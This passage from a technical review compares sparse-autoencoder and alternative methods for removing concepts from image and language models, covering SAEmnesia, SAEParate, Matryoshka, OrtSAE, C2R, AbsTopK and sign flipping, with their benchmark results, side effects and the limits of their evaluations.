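$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} -\log \sigma(v_c),$$

where $T$ is the set of concepts in the image, $v_c$ is the value of the latent assigned to concept $c$ before the TopK step, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the assigned latents respond strongly. Two more terms penalise total activity and correlation between object latents and style latents.

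None of these terms guarantees completeness or isolation. The extra loss rewards the "cat" latent for responding to cats, but it doesn't penalise that latent for responding to dogs or prevent other latents from carrying part of "cat". Only the general penalty on activity discourages either problem.

The method still improved on SAeUron, averaging 91.5 percent for objects against 82.3 in the same comparison. It also needed much weaker edits, with an average $\gamma$ of −6.6 instead of −21.3. But cats and dogs still shared their most active latent at ten steps. One variant eliminated this overlap but averaged only 79.9 percent overall. The method also did poorly on flames and jellyfish, which tend to blend into the style of a picture.

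Side effects accumulated as Cassano and colleagues removed more objects. Accuracy on the concepts they meant to keep fell from about 90 percent after one removal to 60.9 percent after nine. SAeUron did worse, at 48.4 percent.

Suppressing one latent was also not enough to remove nudity. A detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model and 47 after SAEmnesia suppressed one latent. Suppressing two latents reduced the count to 9, while SAeUron needed 205 latents to reduce it to 18. However, the version with two latents also used a multiplier of −600 instead of −49, so the second latent may not account for all of the further reduction.

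### Training concepts apart

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, blame shared latents for much of the damage to other concepts. Their method, SAEParate, trains the dictionary to give different concepts different patterns of latents. For each training image, it averages the latents' activations over the patches, giving more weight to patches that cross-attention links to the concept's words. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $u_i$, and adds this contrastive loss to the usual one:

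$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, $P(i)$ is the set of other images that show the same concept as image $i$, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and we compare a cat picture with one dog picture and one other cat picture. The two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.9. If the dog picture's similarity to the first cat picture is also 0.9, the first cat picture contributes 0.69 to the loss. If training lowers the dog picture's similarity to 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.02.

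Activations can't be negative at this stage, so two patterns have a similarity of zero only if no latent is active in both. The loss therefore penalises shared latents directly, unlike reconstruction and sparsity losses.

The hardest test is to remove one combination, such as dogs in Cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Cartoon style. The table gives percentages:

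| Method | Target removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

SAEParate averaged 94.5 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for SAeUron and 51.6 percent for SAEmnesia. Of the two older methods, SAeUron mostly destroyed the style and SAEmnesia mostly destroyed the object.

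The comparison gives SAEParate an advantage, though. For this test, Kim and colleagues used the combinations as training labels and especially heavily penalised similarity between images that shared only a style or only an object. SAEmnesia was not designed for combinations. On single objects, SAEParate's lead was much smaller, at 95.1 percent against 91.5 for SAEmnesia and 90.0 for SAeUron.

Training on combinations is also likely to make a whole style harder to remove. If "dogs in Cartoon style" and "flowers in Cartoon style" must have different latents, the dictionary has less room for a general "Cartoon" latent. This resembles absorption, except that it is intentional. One combination becomes easy to remove, but removing Cartoon style altogether could require finding separate latents for all 20 objects. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using different labels for each task, so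 an editor has to know in advance which kind of concept to remove. They also acknowledge that splitting and absorption can still leave part of a target behind.

SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder. In tests on a smaller set of objects, the ordinary dictionary removed 58.1 percent of targets. The hidden layer alone lowered this to 47.6 percent, the contrastive loss alone raised it to 83.8 percent, and the two together raised it to 95.6 percent. But the full method did slightly more damage to styles, with style accuracy of 93.5 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for the ordinary dictionary.

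### Damage that the scores miss

If a horse classifier is used to test whether a horse has been removed, an image with a grey blob in its place counts as a success. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, which shares several authors with SAEmnesia, measures this kind of damage. A vision-language model detected artifacts in 57 percent of images edited with SAeUron and 49.8 percent of those edited with SAEmnesia, compared with 2 percent of unedited images.

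Although SAEmnesia's average benchmark score was above 90 percent, 18 human annotators found artifacts in 90.7 percent of its images in a sample of 150. The vision-language model had found them in 39.5 percent.

The artifacts probably come from the strength of the edits. At a typical multiplier, about 28 percent of the activation values for both methods fell outside the range the U-Net normally produces. To test this explanation, the researchers used the same latents only as detectors, and replaced each patch where they detected the object with a random patch from elsewhere in the same picture. Artifacts fell to 16.3 percent for SAeUron and 15.5 percent for SAEmnesia, with only slightly less forgetting.

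Style accuracy after removing an object also rose, from 74.1 to 86.6 percent for SAeUron and from 88.5 to 98.0 percent for SAEmnesia. Much of the apparent entanglement between objects and styles may therefore come from overly strong edits rather than shared latents. But the replacement patches have an advantage because they come from the same picture and already have the right style.

Detecting objects with SAeUron's latents also has limits. Replacing only the patches where the latents fired removed 49.1 percent of targets. Replacing the neighbouring patches as well raised this to 85.4 percent. Evidence of the object had apparently spread beyond the patches where the latents fired.

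A high forgetting score can be misleading if the removal method also damages images for unrelated prompts. Xiahou and colleagues found that SAeUron removed 97.4 percent of targets from Stable Diffusion v1.4, slightly more than their own method. But it changed the images for unrelated prompts far more, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of the difference between two sets of images) of 267, compared with 82 for their method. They had to adapt SAeUron for this comparison, so the result may not show it at its best.

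Classifiers can also understate how well a concept has been removed. When Cywiński and Deja attacked their edited model with optimised prompts, the benchmark counted many attacks as successful even though the object was still absent. With no object to recognise, the classifier's labels were effectively guesses, and some matched the target by chance.

### Concepts spread over many latents

Removal can also be visibly incomplete. Xiahou and colleagues found that suppressing one latent in SDXL-Turbo could remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active latents for "church" left the church in place. Churches and parachutes involved more latents than nudity or Van Gogh's style did, and those latents were more dispersed. Even when the method removed a parachute's shape, bits of fabric sometimes remained.

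The researchers suggest that this dispersion explains why the method forgot parachutes less well. Their results on other models complicate that explanation. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept:

| Concept | SDXL-Turbo, one step | SDXL-Turbo, four steps | SDXL | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 94.2 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
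| Van Gogh | 95.9 | 62.5 | 93.6 | 91.6 |
| Church | 84.4 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Parachute | 45.6 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Parachutes were the hardest concept to remove from SDXL-Turbo but the easiest to remove from the other two models. SDXL-Turbo is a faster version of SDXL, and the same autoencoders work on both, so a difference in the latents probably doesn't fully explain this. With four steps, the method also removed churches more often than Van Gogh's style, although churches involve more latents. Concepts that involve many latents are probably harder to remove, as in language models, but four concepts are too few to show how much the number of latents matters.

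### Restoring concepts after other kinds of erasure

Many methods for erasing concepts from image generators change the model's weights and don't use autoencoders. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six methods that don't use autoencoders, covering objects, artistic styles, copyrighted content and nudity. They used autoencoders only as probes, to test whether an edited model that no longer produced a concept could still be made to produce it.

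Objects and nudity often reappeared. Most styles and copyrighted characters or logos showed little recovery, with some exceptions. Suppressing a concept under ordinary prompts therefore did not reliably show that the model could no longer produce it.

The researchers caution that recovering a concept does not prove the edited model had kept it, because their probes contain information about the concept from the original model. A recovery shows that the edited model still responds to this information, but the model may be building the concept from what the probe supplies. A failed recovery is also inconclusive, because a probe they did not try might succeed.

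The automatic detector also counted some pictures as recoveries when they contained textures or parts associated with the concept, but not the whole concept in the requested scene.

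## Changing the dictionary or using another basis

The usual training loss encourages absorption, and also hedging when there are too few latents, so several groups have changed the loss. Others don't use a dictionary. They either remove a concept along a direction learned from labelled examples or train the network itself to represent concepts separately. The evidence for the new dictionaries comes mostly from absorption rates and the probe-based tests SCR and TPP. Researchers have seldom checked what a model writes after they use one of these dictionaries to edit it.

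### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka training targets absorption and splitting by requiring the general latents to be useful on their own. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B as follows:

1. Encode the activation and keep the most active latents, as in an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder.
2. Reconstruct the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone and record the squared error.
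3. Add the contributions of the later latents in stages, recording the error again at 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.
4. Minimise the sum of the five errors, plus a small term that discourages dead latents.

The "animal" and "elephant" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has room only for the "animal" latent. If that latent does not fire on elephants, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing of $p+q$, and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the squared error on every elephant but reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\,\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

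But the inner dictionary is a small dictionary, and small dictionaries hedge. Take the earlier proportions, with elephants on a share $b = 0.05$ of inputs and other animals on $a = 0.15$, and tied latents without constants or a penalty. Tilt the "animal" latent towards "elephant" by an angle $\theta$, and let the second latent supply whatever the first misses on elephants. The two nested errors then add up to

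$$2a\sin^2\theta + b\,(1-\sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = b/a$. For a single latent the condition was $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$, so the outer error roughly halves the tilt without removing it. The "animal" latent becomes $(0.987,\ 0.160)$. Switching it off gives:

| Dictionary | An elephant, (1, 1) | Another animal, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Hedged, one latent | (−0.19, 0.64) | (0.08, −0.28) |
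| Nested | (−0.13, 0.82) | (0.03, −0.16) |
| Ideal result | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

In this example, nesting is clearly the best of the three for removing "animal", though still not clean.

At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary, and a first letter needed one latent on average instead of three. In the model trained on children's stories, the latent for female words kept firing on "Lily" even though "Lily" also had its own latent. Reconstruction was slightly worse (70 percent of the variance instead of 72), and training took about 50 percent longer. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger subsets more weight in the loss, the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved, but absorption and SCR got worse.

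Matryoshka dictionaries also scored highest on SCR and TPP among the seven types compared. Both tests zero latents, so they concern removal, but Chanin's audit found serious faults in them. More reassuringly, Matryoshka dictionaries also matched the known concepts best in *SynthSAEBench*. But on small models trained to play chess, where the correct features are the positions on the board, they were no better than other types.

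The nested loss doesn't make latents consistent from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to fix this by training repeatedly. After each run, they score the latents in the innermost group by their effect on the language model's predictions, keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the total effect, freeze that set's encoder directions, and retrain everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections. New dictionaries built around them improved on several *SAEBench* scores. A fixed core would save an editor from having to find a concept again in each new dictionary, but only if one of the 197 latents represents that concept.

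### Penalties on similar latents

An absorbing latent contains part of the general latent's direction, so the two point in similar directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise this similarity directly. For a dictionary of $m$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, they add

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_i \Big(\max_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

to the loss, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. To save computation, they look for each latent's nearest neighbour only within a random group of 8,192, which they redraw at every step.

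In the two-concept example, the absorbing directions $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so each latent adds 0.5 to the sum, while the desired directions add nothing. But real absorption can be much harder to detect. The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for words starting with S, which would add about 0.01. The penalty also depends only on a latent's nearest neighbour, which for "short" may well be the latent for another word about length.

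Even so, the penalty cut absorption by 65 percent at an L0 of 70 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. It also reduced composition, in which one latent represents a combination such as "red square" instead of "red" or "square" alone. In Llama-3-8B, absorption fell from 0.148 to 0.070 and the SCR score rose from 0.103 to 0.151. Matryoshka SAEs did better on both, at 0.022 and 0.191, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

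Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, short for Cross-sample Consistency Regularization, argue that the underlying fault is scoring sparsity one input at a time. Their penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big),$$

where $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$, $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity (or 0 if it is negative), and $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations over a whole batch.

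Take a batch with 15 other animals and 5 elephants. The hoped-for dictionary has a total activity of 25 and the absorbing one 22.1, so an ordinary L1 penalty prefers absorption. The norms over the batch reverse the order:

$$\sqrt{20}+\sqrt5 = 6.71 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{15}+\sqrt{10} = 7.03 .$$

This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares only the cases of no absorption and complete absorption. If the "elephant" latent takes over only 37 percent of the "animal" direction, the norms add up to 6.50, which is lower than in either case. Minimizing the norms alone would therefore lead to partial absorption. The factor $\rho_i^2$ rules this out here because it is zero only when the directions are perpendicular. So in this example C2R depends on keeping directions apart, much as OrtSAE does, with a stronger push for very active latents. Jin and colleagues state that their guarantee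 is conditional, and they found that the condition held for 88.1 percent of the absorbing pairs they checked.

Their comparison of four methods used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and an L0 of 100. The absorption rates are averages of five runs:

| Dictionary | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
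| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |

Jin and colleagues say C2R has the lowest absorption rate, but their own figures show a lower rate for Matryoshka, and the intervals for C2R and OrtSAE overlap. C2R reconstructs slightly better than Matryoshka. By the standards of Chanin's audit, the gain in SCR over BatchTopK is probably real, but the gap between C2R and Matryoshka and all the differences in TPP are too small to trust.

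RAVEL held up best in that audit among the tests that edit a model, and these changes to the dictionary hardly affected its scores. Korznikov and colleagues found equivalent scores for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, and C2R scored about the same as BatchTopK. RAVEL swaps attributes instead of removing them, so a dictionary could get better at removal without scoring higher on RAVEL. Still, dictionaries with much less absorption have not produced visibly more precise edits on this test.

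Both penalties also assume that separate concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. If the network stores two related concepts at an angle of 60 degrees, a dictionary that pushes their directions closer to perpendicular will misrepresent at least one of them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. Perpendicular decoder directions also don't guarantee separate effects in later layers, as the "science" and "past tense" example showed.

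### Opposites and lost strengths

Ordinary latents can't be negative, so a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female, needs two latents. *AbsTopK* allows negative latents by keeping the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and preserving their signs, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Zeroing that latent removes both ends of the concept, while zeroing only its positive values removes just the "man" end.

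The paper compares AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at two layers in each of four language models. AbsTopK had the highest SCR and TPP scores in all eight settings. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for example, its SCR score was 0.35, against 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU. AbsTopK should suit this kind of task because the test switches off a fixed number of latents, and gender would otherwise take up two of them.

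The paper also includes a test of removing hazardous biology knowledge, and AbsTopK did best in six of the eight settings. But four of the settings use GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, where every method scored between 0.71 and 0.80. If the score is one minus accuracy, random guessing among four options would give 0.75, so these two models probably had no such knowledge to remove.

Signed latents may be harder to interpret. When Jin and colleagues measured how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a description, AbsTopK, which uses signed latents, scored 0.676 and TopK scored 0.876. Someone who chooses which latents to edit by their descriptions would lose some of the benefit of signed latents.

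Cui and colleagues address the weak recovery of concepts that share dimensions. Their reweighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Gamma\,(h-\hat h)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix with a positive weight for each dimension of the activation. Dimensions that mix more concepts get smaller weights, so that interference has less influence on training.

Reweighting the reconstruction loss can change which latents the dictionary learns, but it can't restore information that the activation has lost. In Cui and colleagues' example of shrinking, strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 became latent activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Those latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the loss is zero under any weights, even though the squared error in the strengths is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$. Cui and colleagues report that reweighting makes latents more interpretable and more specific to one concept,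 but neither result tests concept removal.

### Directions learned from labels

If an editor can label examples of a concept, a dictionary may be unnecessary. *AxBench*, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that simple baselines, including prompting and differences between average activations, outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study of classifiers, found that latents had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. Martin-Linares and Ling draw the same conclusion from *SAEBench*, where probes trained on raw activations often matched or beat latents.

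*AbsTopK* provides a direct comparison. Its experiments steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B towards safer answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and measured the damage with MMLU. The supervised method used the difference between two averages. These are averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | HarmBench, higher is safer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.0 | 64.8 |
| JumpReLU latents | 74.2 | 61.9 |
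| TopK latents | 73.8 | 62.0 |
| AbsTopK latents | 75.6 | 63.7 |
| Difference in averages | 75.9 | 63.5 |

The supervised direction beat the JumpReLU and TopK latents on both measures in all four settings, while AbsTopK performed about as well as the supervised direction. Part of the gap may therefore arise because JumpReLU and TopK don't allow negative activations, whereas a difference between averages can push in either direction. However, the experiments tested adding a behaviour rather than removing a concept.

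When labels for a concept are available, *LEACE* can remove it and guarantee that no linear classifier can recover it, a guarantee no dictionary matches. Removing the difference between the average activations with and without the concept is less safe, because that difference also picks up correlated concepts, as it did with "elephant".

The best reply is that labels exist only for concepts somebody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who doesn't suspect that a profession classifier relies on gender won't collect the labels needed to erase it, but might notice a latent for "she" and "her" among those that matter most to the classifier. They could then label some biographies by gender and remove it with a supervised method. This seems better than using the same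 latents both to find the concept and to remove it, although it helps only if the dictionary has a recognisable latent for the unwanted concept.

### Flipping the signs of raw dimensions

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use the individual dimensions of the residual stream, without a dictionary or training. For each concept, they take about 50 example words and find the dimensions whose sign differs most consistently between those words and the rest of the vocabulary. They detect the concept in a new token by counting how many of these dimensions have the expected sign. For 175 concepts in four language models, this method separated a concept's words from other words almost perfectly.

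To suppress a concept, they flip those signs while the model runs. This lowered the scores of the concept's words by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model. Flipping random dimensions, or the dimensions of an unrelated set, had no effect. By comparison, switching off single-token latents in Gemma-2-2B lowered a token's score by only 0.26 on average, even in the last quarter of the layers. However, flipping signs is a much stronger edit than zeroing one latent, because it subtracts twice each entry's value and had an effect only when it changed about 200 to 500 dimensions.

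The controls show that the choice of dimensions matters for the target concept. But they don't measure how much the edit harms other concepts, so they provide little evidence about whether it isolates the target. It is too early to say that the method is as precise as switching off latents.

It is also unclear whether the raw dimensions are special. Nalagatla and colleagues found that keeping only the signs of the final activation preserved 56 to 94 percent of accuracy on the model's top five predictions. But if the entries of a vector are roughly normally distributed, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original, and this would still hold after a random rotation. A pattern over hundreds of dimensions is also a kind of direction. The method may work because it finds a reasonable direction from a short list of words, much as a difference between averages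 does.

Nalagatla and colleagues grouped words with similar sign patterns and, without using labels, found between 37,000 and 680,000 candidate concepts per model. Sparse autoencoders are therefore not the only way to look for concepts nobody has listed, though these groups consist of single words and may miss concepts that depend on a longer context.

### Building separation into the network

All of these methods work with the network's existing activations. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) change the network as well. They train a dictionary with a penalty on the squared inner products between all pairs of decoder directions, freeze the decoder, and insert the dictionary into the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They then fine-tune the language model on mathematics problems with every activation passing through the dictionary, so the later layers learn to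 use the separated directions.

The theory behind this gives an upper bound on how far the output after an edit departs from an ideal, isolated edit. In a linear model with $d$ decoder directions of length 1, the part of the bound that depends on the edit is proportional to

$$\delta^2\,(d-1)\,\mu ,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the edit and $\mu$ is the average squared inner product between two different directions. Doubling an edit thus quadruples this term. The penalty reduces $\mu$, but only up to a point. A dictionary with 28 times as many latents as dimensions cannot push $(d-1)\mu$ below 27. At best it can spread the overlap thinly over many pairs, where a latent's activation threshold may filter it out.

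To test the edits, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and swapped them in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9 percent of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty. The model solved about as many problems, and the text and the other active latents changed slightly less. But with weaker penalties, the text changed more than with no penalty.

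Swapping includes switching off the old latent, but the main reported number measures whether the new name appears, so the experiment mainly tests steering. It is also an easy test of isolation, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on anyone's name, as Miller and colleagues point out. A harder test would change a quantity that the solution uses and check whether only the steps that depend on it change.

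*Sparse Concept Anchoring*, from December 2025, describes a way to separate a concept from others while the network learns its representation. Extra terms in the loss pull labelled examples of the concept towards a chosen direction or set of dimensions and spread the other examples out. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the examples need labels. After training, an editor can suppress the concept by projecting out its direction, or remove it permanently by deleting the weights for its dimensions.

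Unlike most of the new dictionaries, this method has been tested directly on concept removal. In small autoencoders, deleting the reserved dimensions raised the reconstruction error for the target concept almost to its theoretical limit and had very little effect on concepts at right angles to it. But these were toy networks with simple data, and the experimenters chose the concept before training. A language model would have many more ways to store the same information elsewhere, and removing a concept that hadn't been anchored would require retraining the model.
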